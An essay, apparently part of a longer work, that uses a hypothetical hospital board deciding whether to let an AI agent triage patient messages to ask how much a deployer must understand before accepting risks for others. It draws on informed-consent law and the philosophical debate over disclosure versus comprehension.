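# What an AI deployer must understand before accepting risks on other people's behalf

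## Who accepts the risks of an AI system, and on whose behalf

When an organisation uses an AI system in its own work, somebody there approves the use and accepts the risk that the system will go wrong. The harm often falls on other people, such as patients, customers, employees or passers-by. "Deployer" means both the organisation and the people inside it who approve the use. The developer is the company that trained the model and supplies it. The affected people are those who may be harmed by a deployment they did not decide on.

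Doctors, judges and philosophers have argued for decades about what a patient must know before an operation. Much of the vocabulary for discussing how much a deployer must understand before it may accept risks for others comes from that debate. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, raise this kind of question in a new setting. A developer builds such a model for no particular job and sells access to organisations that put it to uses the developer may never hear of.

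### A hospital board and its inbox

A hypothetical hospital receives about two thousand messages a week through its patient portal, the website where patients write to their doctors. A handful of medical assistants read the messages in order of arrival and pass the worrying ones to a nurse or doctor, but three of the assistants have left. The board is considering whether to give the sorting to an AI agent, a frontier model with permission to open each message, look up the patient's record and place the message in a ranked list. Messages near the top would get an answer the same day, while those near the bottom could wait three working days.

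Real clinics are in a similar position. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a study of AI triage for patients on Medicaid (the US public insurance for people with low incomes), assistants or care coordinators usually read messages first, and clinics in poorly served areas often lack the staff to do it. Doctors tend to work through an inbox from the top, so the order of messages matters. That was one reason why Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, collected 1,569 messages to test how well language models rank them by urgency. They knew of no accepted standard of urgency outside emergency medicine, and clinicians differ over what counts as urgent depending on their specialty, their experience and whether they work in the country or a city. So the researchers and a team of clinicians drew up a six-level scale. Every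 model did worse as the two messages in a pair came closer in urgency, and small off-the-shelf models scored 15 or 16 points below versions trained for the task. The board's agent would be a much larger model, so those scores are weak evidence of how well it would do. But the board faces the same lack of a standard, and nobody can measure how often the agent gets urgency wrong until the hospital decides what "urgent" means.

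Each party knows something different. The developer knows how the model behaved in its own tests, including where it failed. It publishes part of this, as some laws now require, in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It knows nothing about this hospital's patients. Board members know the budget, the vacancies and roughly how long patients wait today, but they know only what the supplier's presentation and a memo from the IT department told them about the model. The assistants know, for instance, that older farmers in the district tend to call chest pain indigestion, which neither the presentation nor the memo mentions. They can also guess how carefully anyone will check the bottom of a ranked list on a Friday afternoon. Patients know their symptoms and how a lost day would affect them, but most won't know that software ranks their messages.

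The people who know least about the system suffer the worst harm. Suppose a woman writes that she is tired and that her calf has ached since a long flight, and the agent ranks her message 140th, just above a request for a parking permit. If the ache is a blood clot, she may die. Another patient may wait a day longer because the agent wrongly marked someone else's message as urgent. The nurse who opens the woman's message on the third day will face the complaint, the hospital may pay damages, the developer may lose a customer, and the board members might lose their seats.

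If the board turned the proposal down, the woman's message might wait just as long, because there are three vacancies and messages are read in order of arrival. The board would have accepted that risk on her behalf too. It has to compare two risks to other people, and it probably understands the existing one better.

### What informed consent consists of

In medicine, the person who bears a risk normally accepts it herself, though this is fairly recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts that the Hippocratic tradition told physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and that informed consent came to dominate clinical practice only during the twentieth century. One person consents to another doing something to her, under some description of what it is. Valid consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong her. An operation without any consent can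 legally be battery, however well the surgeon performs it.

Informed consent has five elements. Disclosure means the doctor tells the patient what she knows about the risks, the benefits and the alternatives, including no treatment. Understanding means the patient grasps this information, and philosophers dispute whether consent is valid without it. Capacity is the ability to make the decision. Unconscious patients and small children lack it, so a surrogate with the authority to choose for them, such as a parent or guardian, decides instead. Voluntariness excludes coercion, which most philosophers define, roughly, as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off than she is or should be unless she agrees. Authorisation is the act of giving permission, such as signing a form or holding out an arm to a nurse with a syringe. A patient can usually withdraw that permission, whereas someone who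 has signed a contract to sell a car cannot back out.

The woman with the sore calf has capacity, but few of the other conditions on this list are met. Nobody has told her about the agent, so she can't understand what she would be consenting to. If the portal is the only practical way to reach her doctor, her use of it may not be fully voluntary. This is contested, because a sick person whose only option is an unpleasant drug can surely still consent to it. She has not authorised anything, unless a line in the portal's terms of use counts.

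The hospital could fairly reply that nobody expects a long explanation of the risks before a routine blood draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the need for consent as a matter of degree, which rises with the risk, the stakes and how much the choice depends on contested values. Sorting messages may be more like drawing blood than like surgery, but that depends on how often the sorting goes wrong and how badly, and the board may not know either.

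### Three legal standards of disclosure

Courts have focused mostly on disclosure, deciding which risks a doctor must mention. They have used three standards: what a professional would say, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the actual patient would want to know.

The professional standard comes from a 1957 English case. John Bolam, who had severe depression, agreed to electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and did not warn him that the induced seizure could break bones, although six other patients there had suffered fractures. The seizure drove both of Bolam's thigh bones through the sockets of his pelvis. He sued for negligence and lost. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether doctors should mention the danger, and one argued that full details might drive a patient away. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical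 men* (2021), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. The judge also said, according to *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)* (2015), that the jury might well not blame a doctor for failing to stress dangers he believed to be minimal.

Fifteen years later, an American appeal court took the patient's side. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain, had an operation on his spine. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis at about one per cent but did not mention it, because he thought it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Robinson (1972) doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose,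 and feared that witnesses would present mere silence as a custom. He also reasoned that letting the profession decide what to reveal would take the decision about treatment away from the patient. He held that a doctor must disclose material risks, meaning those to which a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give weight. Robinson conceded that a standard based on what the individual patient would find significant would be best for the patient, but said it would force doctors to guess at what they could hardly know.

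Britain followed in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and for diabetic mothers the risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during birth is 9 to 10 per cent. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this, and later explained that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he suffered cerebral palsy from lack of oxygen. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Kerr and Reed (2015) stopped applying the Bolam test to the disclosure of risks. They held that a risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable patient, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would matter to the particular patient.

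Much in that case depended on how the judges described the risk. The lower courts had looked at the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was tiny. Kerr and Reed looked at the roughly one in ten chance of the emergency itself, which was frightening enough for the mother. They also refused to judge whether a risk was material by percentages alone, since a risk's importance depends on the alternatives and on what the patient values. The hospital board could face the same difficulty, because "The agent will rank some urgent messages too low" and "one patient may die in ten years" could both be true of the same system, and the board could react very differently to them.

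Professional opinion has a smaller role than it once did, but it still determines which treatments a doctor may rule out. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered a hypothetical doctor who reasonably rules out six of ten possible treatments. She must discuss the other four with the patient, but the support of a responsible body of medical opinion is enough to justify ruling out the six.

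Oklahoma went furthest in basing the test on the individual patient. Norma Jo Scott had a hysterectomy that left her incontinent until three further operations corrected it, and she said that nobody had warned her of the risk. Doolin (1979), in *Scott v. Bradford*, held that a risk is material if it would probably affect the patient's decision, and that a jury must then ask whether this particular patient would have refused the operation. Four of the nine judges would have kept Robinson's test, which asks what a reasonable patient would have done. Scott still lost, because the jury had already found for the surgeon and the court let the verdict stand. The same court later applied the rule to who does the work, when Colbert (2017), in *Hurley v. Kirk*, held that a surgeon needs the patient's informed consent before someone who is not a doctor performs significant parts of the operation. A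 patient could make a similar complaint if no one told her that an AI agent read her message first, though the ruling concerned surgery and a heightened risk of injury.

All three standards govern what the doctor says rather than what the patient understands. Robinson wrote in a footnote that a doctor discharges the duty by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor, does not fully grasp it. In Oklahoma a patient has to prove that the doctor failed to inform her, that she would have refused if she had known, and that the undisclosed risk came about and injured her. Kerr and Reed came closest to requiring comprehension. They described a dialogue whose aim is for the patient to understand, and said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature.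 A developer could do much the same to a hospital board with a two-hundred-page system card. But even Kerr and Reed's standard requires only reasonable care in explaining, so a patient who misunderstood a clear and careful explanation would probably have no claim.

No one can disclose a risk they do not know about. Robinson noted that a doctor might still be at fault for not having known, but he set that problem aside. The problem is large for a general-purpose model, because the developer has never tried the agent on this hospital's inbox.

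### When the board says yes

In each of these cases, the patient who listens to the doctor also bears the consequences. The board listens to the developer much as a patient listens to a doctor, but it then decides what will happen to people who were never part of the conversation.

To consent is to waive a right, and people can waive only their own rights. The board members hold no rights over the body of the woman with the clot, so their vote cannot be consent in the ordinary sense. It is risk acceptance, a decision to proceed despite a known risk, which may fall on other people. If the agent buries her message, the board's vote does not weaken her complaint against the hospital. The board is not her surrogate either, because a surrogate decides for someone who cannot, and most of the hospital's patients can decide for themselves.

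The hospital would have difficulty getting each patient's consent for a ranked list, because moving one message up moves another down, and a patient who agrees to the agent cannot agree for the person below her in the queue. Individual consent can also be poor protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach, a risk few patients could assess, and where technical and legal safeguards may do more good than a consent form.

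Institutions accept risks for other people all the time. A change to traffic rules can alter accident rates on a large scale, and nobody thinks that every citizen must consent to it first. Hospital managers decide how many nurses work at night. Kerr and Reed remarked that treatment now depends partly on decisions about resources and costs by people who are not doctors, and that these decisions are generally matters of institutional responsibility, open to challenge under public law. Robinson did not consider whether a hospital has its own duty to disclose risks, because nobody in the case had raised the question. Accepting risks for other people can therefore be legitimate without their consent, but the consent cases do not settle what makes it legitimate or how much the people accepting the risks must know.

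The legal test of materiality also fits a board badly. For a deployer, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the decider's position would consider it significant to the decision. Patients have every reason to attend to risks to their own bodies, but a reasonable board might worry more about lawsuits and the budget than about a patient's sore calf, unless its position includes a duty to weigh the patients' interests as they would. Unlike a patient, a board member who signs without reading risks someone else's health.

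People disagree about what a board in this position must understand. One view is that consent requires understanding every important risk, which would set a high bar for anyone who accepts risks for someone else. Some philosophers argue instead that honest disclosure matters more than whether the listener understands everything. A third view, based on parents, guardians and other surrogates, is that people who decide for others must understand more than people who decide for themselves. Some would say that no amount of understanding by the board is enough, because only the people affected can accept the risk. Another view, which draws on recent work on AI safety decisions, is that the deployer must write down what it understands, and someone must test that understanding, before the agent sorts its first message.

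## The view that consent requires understanding every important risk

Courts have mostly regulated what doctors tell patients, but most writers on research ethics also hold that a person's consent is valid only if she understands everything important that the other side had a duty to tell her. Millum and Bromwich (2021) call this the "standard view" in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* They reject it, but report that most scholars who have analysed informed consent defend some version of it. On this view, a patient doesn't have to memorise the research coordinator's phone number, but if a doctor clearly explains four serious risks and she understands only three, her consent is invalid.

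If the same holds for people who accept risks for others, the hospital board could not properly approve its AI agent until the members understood every important way the agent might harm patients.

### What the research codes require

In 1947, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners set out ten principles for research, which became *The Nuremberg Code*. The first requires a subject to have enough "knowledge and comprehension" of the experiment to make "an understanding and enlightened decision", so the researcher must tell him its purpose, methods and hazards. Everyone who starts, directs or works on the experiment also has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent, and cannot escape that duty by delegating it.

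The Belmont Report (1979), written by a US national commission, says that investigators must find out whether a subject has understood the information, and that this duty grows with the seriousness of the risk. It adds that an oral or written test might sometimes be suitable. The commission also found the disclosure standards used by courts too weak for research, because professional custom is no guide where the work is new, and a volunteer taking an unnecessary risk may want to know far more than a patient who needs care. Hospital boards that buy AI agents also have little custom to follow.

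Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a physician must make sure that a potential participant has understood the information before asking for consent. The association kept that order when it revised the declaration in 2024 and added that the explanation must be in plain language.

The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded, similarly allow researchers to seek consent only after making sure that the person has "adequate understanding of the material facts". The guidelines list 26 items that every participant must be told about, though the information leaflet should preferably fit on two or three pages. Whoever asks for consent must also be able to answer questions. Researchers must ask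 again if the study changes substantially or new information about its risks emerges. By that rule, the hospital board would have to reconsider its approval whenever the developer replaced the model behind the agent.

The codes agree closely, but they are rules for research, and stating a rule doesn't show that it is right. Millum and Bromwich also pointed out that researchers still enroll people even though studies repeatedly find that many participants misunderstand their trials. Either a great deal of medical research is seriously unethical, or many researchers don't fully accept the rule as written.

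### Consent as authorisation

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) gave the most influential philosophical defence of this view in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. They noticed that people use "informed consent" to mean two things. One is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, for example because the patient has signed the right form in front of a witness. The other is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from other people's control.

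A person can give either kind of consent without the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, nineteen-year-old Carol agrees to give a kidney to her badly injured twin after long discussions with the transplant team. Her parents, who were away in Nepal, sue the hospital because the state's legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. Carol authorised the operation as fully as anyone could, but her consent did not count under the rules. The reverse could happen under a North Carolina statute, which treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. A patient who had been told nothing could also count as having consented if a reasonable person would have agreed. The law professor Jay Katz thought American courts had turned informed consent into a "cruel hoax" by reducing it to a duty to warn. Faden and Beauchamp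 took him to mean that consent which satisfied the courts often fell short of real authorisation.

Authorising an act also takes more than going along with it. The person must use whatever right or power she has to give someone else the right to act, take on some of the responsibility for what follows, and understand that she is doing this. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not give permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp thought that patients often submit to doctors in the same way. When a survey asked Americans what informed consent meant, one of the most common answers was that the patient lets the doctor do whatever he sees fit.

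This idea fits the hospital board better than most of consent theory. The board has authority over its own inbox and can let an agent sort it. But if its members believe that the developer will be responsible for every mistake, they have misunderstood the effect of their own vote. The idea still fits only partly, because Faden and Beauchamp meant their account for medicine and research, and a board cannot use it to give away patients' rights.

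Their standard is demanding, but they asked for substantial rather than full understanding because requiring full understanding would make valid consent unattainable. They also accepted that institutions must weigh the drawbacks of strict rules for hospitals, science and patients. An institution may therefore settle for rules that accept some poorly understood consent, but whoever defends the gap between those rules and the standard has the burden of proof.

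### Why telling is not enough

The law professor Alexander Capron, whom Millum and Bromwich quote, made the shortest argument for the standard view. He wrote that comprehension must be essential to informed consent because disclosure "would otherwise be pointless". A surgeon mentions the risk of paralysis so that the patient can weigh it against her back pain. If she thinks "paralysis" means a numb leg for an afternoon, the warning has not helped her decide. Thaddeus Pope, another legal scholar, has also argued that complete disclosure is not enough.

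What we expect of doctors seems to support Capron. A surgeon who needs an operation she has performed hundreds of times can consent to it without being told the risks. Faden and Beauchamp used a case like this to argue that disclosure is a way of producing understanding, not part of the meaning of informed consent. Someone who already understands does not need it. Suppose instead that a doctor gives an excellent explanation that has worked well with similar patients, then discovers that this patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people's intuition is that the doctor should make some effort to explain again. She would have no such duty if disclosure were all that mattered.

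These arguments rest on the principle of respect for autonomy, which Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, described as the justification for requiring informed consent. Patients usually know better than their doctors what they want from life and what they would give up for it. A patient who misunderstands her options can still say yes or no, but her answer may not reflect what she wants. Beauchamp added that she must understand the doctor's recommendation as well as the facts. A board would likewise need to understand both if its supplier recommended letting the agent work without a nurse checking the list.

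Even so, these arguments don't establish the standard view. The duty to explain again shows that understanding is worth some effort, but a doctor could have that duty even if the patient's consent was already valid. The surgeon's case shows that disclosure is sometimes unnecessary, but not that missing a single important risk makes consent invalid. Critics also have counterexamples, mostly about risks that nobody knows about yet.

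### Two tests of what must be understood

Nobody can understand every fact about an operation, so the view needs a way to pick out the facts that matter. Millum and Bromwich found two tests for this in the literature. Under the interests test, which they attribute to the bioethicists David Wendler and Christine Grady, a person must understand every fact about the procedure that is relevant to her interests. Under the relevance test, she must understand every fact that she would herself consider relevant to her decision. Faden and Beauchamp defend a version of this second test.

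A drug's serious side effects normally pass both tests, because they matter to the patient's health and she would want to know about them. But the tests can give different results. Heparin, a common blood thinner, is made from pig intestines. Its origin makes no difference to how well it works, yet some Muslim, Jewish or vegetarian patients would consider it highly relevant. Conversely, a man might want a drug that will get him to his daughter's wedding next month and say he does not care what it does to his kidneys in ten years. The kidney damage bears on his interests, but he might not count it as relevant to his decision. The tests would agree more often under a broad enough idea of a person's interests, one that included his religion and his daughter's wedding.

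For patients the difference is fairly small, because the person who decides also bears the risk and usually cares what happens to her.

### How well one must understand a risk

Defenders of this view must also say how well a person must understand each important risk. CIOMS asks only for "adequate" understanding and doesn't define it. Millum and Bromwich suggested reading this charitably, so that a person could reasonably be expected to know roughly how bad and how likely the most common and most serious harms are. It would be absurd to require knowing the exact size and probability of every possible harm.

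For the hospital, the most common harm is probably a delay of a day or two for someone who is uncomfortable but not in danger, and the most serious is a death. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 messages a week are urgent, and that the agent ranks one in twenty of those too low. That makes two mistakes a week, or about a hundred a year. If one in two hundred of these delays ends in death or lasting injury, the hospital should expect such a case about every two years. These numbers are invented, but a board with adequate understanding would have estimates of this kind for both the agent and the current queue.

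A supplier could truthfully describe the same agent as catching 95 per cent of urgent messages. A board member might remember that figure and still be astonished to hear about the two patients a week. By some measures, she would have understood the risk. Bossert and Strech (2017), in *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent*, noted that researchers on consent have no agreed definition of understanding, which makes their results hard to compare. They distinguished objective understanding, which is correct knowledge of certain facts, from subjective understanding, which is the impression of having understood. Researchers usually measure objective understanding with questionnaires that test knowledge or memory, and the board member could do well on one. Asking her to explain the figure in her own words, another method they list, would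 be more likely to expose the problem. Asking whether she found the presentation clear would tell the hospital very little about what she had understood.

### Whose interests the board must understand

The interests test refers to the interests of the person who consents. Applied literally to the hospital board, it would require members to understand whatever affects the board's own interests or the hospital's. They would need to know what the contract costs and how fast the price can rise, whether the developer will pay if a patient sues, how large a fine for a data leak could be, and whether the agent would let the hospital leave three vacancies unfilled.

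A list based on the patients' interests would instead include which symptoms the agent tends to underrate, whether it does worse with messages in broken English, how long a wrongly ranked message goes unread before somebody notices, and whether a worried patient can still get through by phone.

A death belongs on both lists because it is a catastrophe for the patient and can lead to a lawsuit. But many harms to patients don't hurt the hospital. A woman with a bladder infection who waits three painful days for antibiotics will probably blame the queue, if anything, and hundreds of patients could wait like this without anyone complaining. Such delays may well be the most common harm the agent causes. On the charitable reading of "adequate", the board should know roughly how many delays there are, but if only the hospital's interests count, it could ignore them.

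The relevance test works even worse for a board. It protects a patient with unusual values because she decides what matters to her, but it makes the amount that board members must understand depend on how much they care. If they are thinking only about the budget, they need to understand only the budget, so a board that is indifferent to patients would have to understand the least.

The board could instead consider what its patients would find relevant, but its thousands of patients would disagree. Some would want to know that software will read a message about a miscarriage, even if it ranks the message well, while others would care only about getting a quick answer. Robinson did not want doctors to have to guess what one patient found significant, and the board would have to guess for everyone who uses the portal, or ask some of them.

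The interests test, applied to the interests of the people the system may harm, is therefore probably the version that makes most sense for a deployer. This differs from the test philosophers proposed for patients. A board could understand the whole system card and still fail this test, because the card does not mention the older farmers who describe chest pain as indigestion.

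## The view that honest disclosure matters more than comprehension

Some philosophers think dishonesty by the person asking for consent is the main thing that invalidates it. In their view, someone who has been told the truth in plain words can give valid consent without understanding most of it. If they are right, the hospital board needs to understand far less than the standard view implies, and most of the burden falls on the developer.

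### Understanding as an aspiration

Much of this thinking goes back to a short article that the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan published in *The Lancet* in 2003. In a later version, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), Sreenivasan said that defenders of the standard view make three mistakes. They turn an ethical aspiration into a minimum standard, they make investigators wholly responsible for what participants understand, and they would have to shut down many otherwise ethical studies. A researcher explains a study in the hope that the volunteer will understand it, but it doesn't follow that the volunteer must understand it. Similarly, a teacher explains long division so that her class will learn it, and she may have done her job properly even if one pupil still can't divide.

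That alone doesn't show that understanding is optional. Sreenivasan added that requiring it would endanger valuable research, so defenders of the requirement need a strong reason for it. The obvious reason is that understanding helps people protect their own interests, but some trials are in a participant's interests whether or not she knows the odds. This is true if an ethics committee has approved the trial, it is past the first phase of human testing, and its benefits to her outweigh its risks even without counting the gains to future patients. Sreenivasan concluded that her consent could be "perfectly valid", and suggested treating agreement to such a trial without understanding no differently from refusal without understanding.

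Bromwich (2014) replied in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that no trial fits the argument. Sreenivasan wanted to defend trials whose participants have the "therapeutic misconception", meaning they confuse the aims of research with those of ordinary care. Even when researchers compare two established treatments, they usually need extra blood samples, scans or biopsies, which carry risks and don't benefit the patient. Taking part is therefore slightly worse for her than ordinary care. A few studies need no extra procedures, because the researchers only record how patients fare. But a patient in one of those studies is right to think that her treatment is for her own good, so she doesn't have the misconception.

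Bromwich also rejected the comparison with uninformed refusal. A woman who refuses a biopsy out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has put a needle into her without permission. The claim that no trial qualifies may be slightly too strong, because a trial with a few extra needle sticks could still be the best option for a patient whose ordinary care is poor.

Sreenivasan's argument would do little to help the hospital in any case. It would require someone independent to show that the agent is good for each patient, and the developer is likely to show at most that it is good for patients on average. The older farmers with chest pain could still be worse off than in the current queue.

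### Consent as a fair deal

Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), attacked the standard view from the investigator's side. They treated consent as a transaction between two people, with rules that must be fair to both. If a participant's private confusion could cancel her consent, an investigator could never be sure he was allowed to enrol her. They argued that investigators deserve fair notice of when consent counts, and reasonable limits on their responsibility for what other people understand. On their model, roughly, consent is valid if the investigator treated the participant fairly and reasonably believed she had agreed. They accepted that poor understanding need not invalidate consent to a study comparing two standard treatments.

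This suits a commercial sale well. A developer that has explained its product honestly needs to know that the hospital can't undo the contract by claiming it was confused. But Miller and Wertheimer had two parties in mind, and this deal affects thousands of other people. Even if it is fair to the developer and the hospital, it can still be terrible for the woman with the sore calf.

### A drug with four risks

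Bromwich and Millum gave a more direct argument against the standard view in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2013), and Millum and Bromwich developed it in 2021. They imagined a researcher testing a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. She knows about A and B, but nobody has discovered C or D. She tells a volunteer about A and B and says there may be unknown risks. He understands all of this and takes the drug.

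Now suppose she also knows about C but keeps it to herself. She gives the volunteer the same explanation, and again he understands every word and takes the drug.

His consent seems valid if she didn't know about C and invalid if she was hiding it. But he understands the same things in both cases, and is equally badly placed to protect himself from C. So a gap in his understanding can't be what makes his consent invalid when she hides C.

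A defender of the standard view could answer that the volunteer only has to understand what the researcher knows and ought to tell him. That gives the right verdicts, but Millum and Bromwich objected that it abandons the reason for requiring understanding. Volunteers were supposed to understand the risks so that they could protect their interests or act on their values. Risk C will hurt this man just as badly if nobody knows about it, so on that reasoning he shouldn't need to understand less just because the researcher knows less.

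Another possible answer is that a research participant must understand whatever he could have found out. Millum and Bromwich imagine that an acquaintance of his has just read an unpublished study that mentions a risk, C. He could have learned of C from her, though the researcher could not have told him about it. It would be odd if that made his consent invalid.

The argument refutes the claim that disclosure matters only because it produces understanding. It shows less about how much a person must understand, because in both cases the volunteer understood everything the researcher said. Someone who thinks consent requires understanding could accept both verdicts and still hold that the volunteer's consent would have failed if he had misunderstood A.

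### What the person asking must disclose

Millum and Bromwich's own explanation is that the researcher who hides C takes illegitimate control of the volunteer's decision. She controls him by choosing which facts he gets to consider, much as a thief controls his victim with a knife. Millum and Bromwich call this "fraudulent disclosure", though it requires no bad motive.

Their main example is a 1963 experiment at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, in which three researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity and didn't mention cancer or say that it was an experiment. The researchers thought it made no difference that the cells were cancerous, and wanted to spare the patients needless fear. But if they expected the word "cancer" to frighten patients, they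 had reason to think it might change the patients' answers.

From this account of control, Millum and Bromwich derived a rule. The person asking for consent must disclose a piece of information if, and only if:

- she knows it;
- she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision; and
- she judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him.

A doctor can't steer a patient with a fact she doesn't have, or with one that makes no difference to him. His expectations matter because they determine what he will infer from her silence. For instance, up to a third of people get a headache after a lumbar puncture. A patient expects his doctor to mention anything so common and unpleasant, so if she lists other side effects and leaves this one out, he will conclude that it rarely happens.

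There are exceptions. If a volunteer who has sworn never to help adulterers asks whether the investigators have been faithful to their spouses, the researcher may decline to answer, as long as she says openly that she is declining. But being open about a secret doesn't always justify keeping it. Bromwich and Millum also described a researcher who signs a lucrative contract not to reveal a drug's risks and tells volunteers about it. They thought she had no right to sign it. A developer that calls its test results confidential could be in either position. It may have a good reason to withhold instructions for defeating the agent's safeguards, but it is unlikely to have one for withholding how often the agent misses urgent messages.

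How she explains things matters too. A researcher who describes the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish has in effect disclosed nothing. Jargon can have the same effect. Bromwich and Millum quoted a real consent form that warned of "blockade of transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart". They added that researchers who learn how people commonly misunderstand trials gain a new power over those people, and must change their explanations accordingly. If a developer discovered that boards hear "catches 95 per cent of urgent messages" as "almost never makes a mistake", it could no longer honestly give the figure without explaining it.

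Beyond that, the listener needs only a fair opportunity to understand. In another of their examples, Dawn, who has asthma, looks at a clear consent form for two minutes, gets bored and goes back to watching television. She later tells the investigator that it seems straightforward. Bromwich and Millum thought her consent might be valid, even if her decision was a poor one.

### How little the person consenting must understand

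On this account, a person who gives valid consent must understand just three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. If a patient thinks his doctor is asking about the traffic when she asks to draw his blood, his "yes" isn't consent.

The third item needs more explanation because one can describe any act in countless ways. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argued that both people must understand how the permission changes what one may do to the other. Someone who lets a nurse draw blood allows her to put a thin needle in his arm and remove a small sample, but not to take two pints. In a harder case, Vincent agrees to a muscle biopsy while picturing an ordinary syringe. The form describes a much bigger needle, and he would have refused if he had known its size. Board members could be in Vincent's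 position if they think the agent is a kind of email filter and don't realise that it can open every patient's record.

On this view, people can give valid consent without understanding the risks. You can lend a friend your car without asking why she wants it, and volunteers can agree to take a drug whose dangers nobody knows. Millum and Bromwich concluded that far fewer research participants may have given invalid consent than the standard view implies.

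Millum and Bromwich accepted that enrolling someone in a trial can be wrong even if his consent is valid. Billy, who has epilepsy, is considering a trial in which surgeons will implant a device in his brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the risks. He understands that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may be valid, but in Millum and Bromwich's view enrolling him would probably still be wrong. Researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. This duty is less strict than the duty to obtain valid consent, but it grows with what the participant has at stake and sometimes requires researchers to test what he has understood.

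Bromwich and Rid gave another reason for caution in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?* (2014). People who understand that a study is dangerous tend to avoid it, so those who volunteer for dangerous studies are more likely to have misunderstood the risks. The same might be true of the hospitals that are quickest to buy a risky agent.

In Billy's case, the two views lead to nearly the same advice, but they differ about what a researcher who ignored it would have done wrong. On the standard view, she would have violated his rights by operating without valid consent, while on Millum and Bromwich's view, she would have failed in a duty of care.

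### Dougherty's objections

The dispute continues. Gutmann Koch (2024) argued that American law should put less weight on technical disclosure and more on whether patients understand. The philosopher Tom Dougherty agreed with Millum and Bromwich that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, but disagreed with them about what grounds each one. He published *The Grounds of the Disclosure Requirement for Informed Consent* (2021) as a commentary on their article, and had argued his case at length a year earlier.

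In that earlier paper, *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty objected that "control" and "fraud" are the wrong words for carelessness. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because he believes nobody reads them has failed in his duty, but he isn't controlling anyone. Dougherty compared him to a professor whose sloppy course description leads students to pick the wrong class.

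Dougherty proposes instead that anyone who asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide, and can't rely on consent that results from neglecting that duty. The duty covers whatever we can reasonably expect the person asking to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn of dangers nobody had discovered. A researcher who did so in 2000, knowing the dangers but not disclosing them, could not appeal to the patient's consent.

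Dougherty also thought that people must understand the major risks, however honest the other side has been. He imagined a refugee trapped in a shelter after mortar fire. A medic can drag him out, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysing him. She can instead wait for engineers who would free him safely, but the shelter has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing first and killing him. Or she can prop up the roof with a beam that will crush his foot. They share no language, but she manages to convey by gestures that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

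The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee knows that he is agreeing to let her move him. Dougherty still denied that the thumbs-up is valid consent, because the refugee knows neither the risk of paralysis nor the alternatives. The medic must instead do what is best for him. But he allowed that a patient can consent to an operation without knowing what its minor side effects are, if she knows roughly how likely and how bad they are.

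Bromwich and Millum replied to their critics in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2021), and their other papers already contain parts of an answer to Dougherty. They had said that disclosure can be fraudulent without being legal fraud and without any intention to deceive. They could treat the refugee like Billy and say that his consent is valid but the medic still has a duty of care. This is harder to accept than in Billy's case, because if the thumbs-up gave the medic permission to take an even chance of paralysing him, the refugee could not complain afterwards that she had violated his rights, and many people would think that he could.

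### A developer that hides a risk and one that never looks

Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent discovers in its own tests that the agent underrates messages written in broken English, and leaves this out of the system card and the sales presentation. The developer had every reason to think that a hospital would care about this weakness, and any hospital would expect to be told. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the developer has taken part of the decision away from the board. A long system card could make the omission more misleading. Like the patient who hears a list of side effects without the headache, a board that reads twenty pages of weaknesses will assume that they include the serious ones.

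The rule is harder to apply to a company than to a single researcher. The engineer who ran the test knows the result, but the salesman who meets the board may not. If only the salesman's knowledge counted, the company could comply by keeping its sales staff ignorant. The sensible reading is that the developer must disclose what anyone in the company knows and could be expected to pass on, though Millum and Bromwich didn't discuss this.

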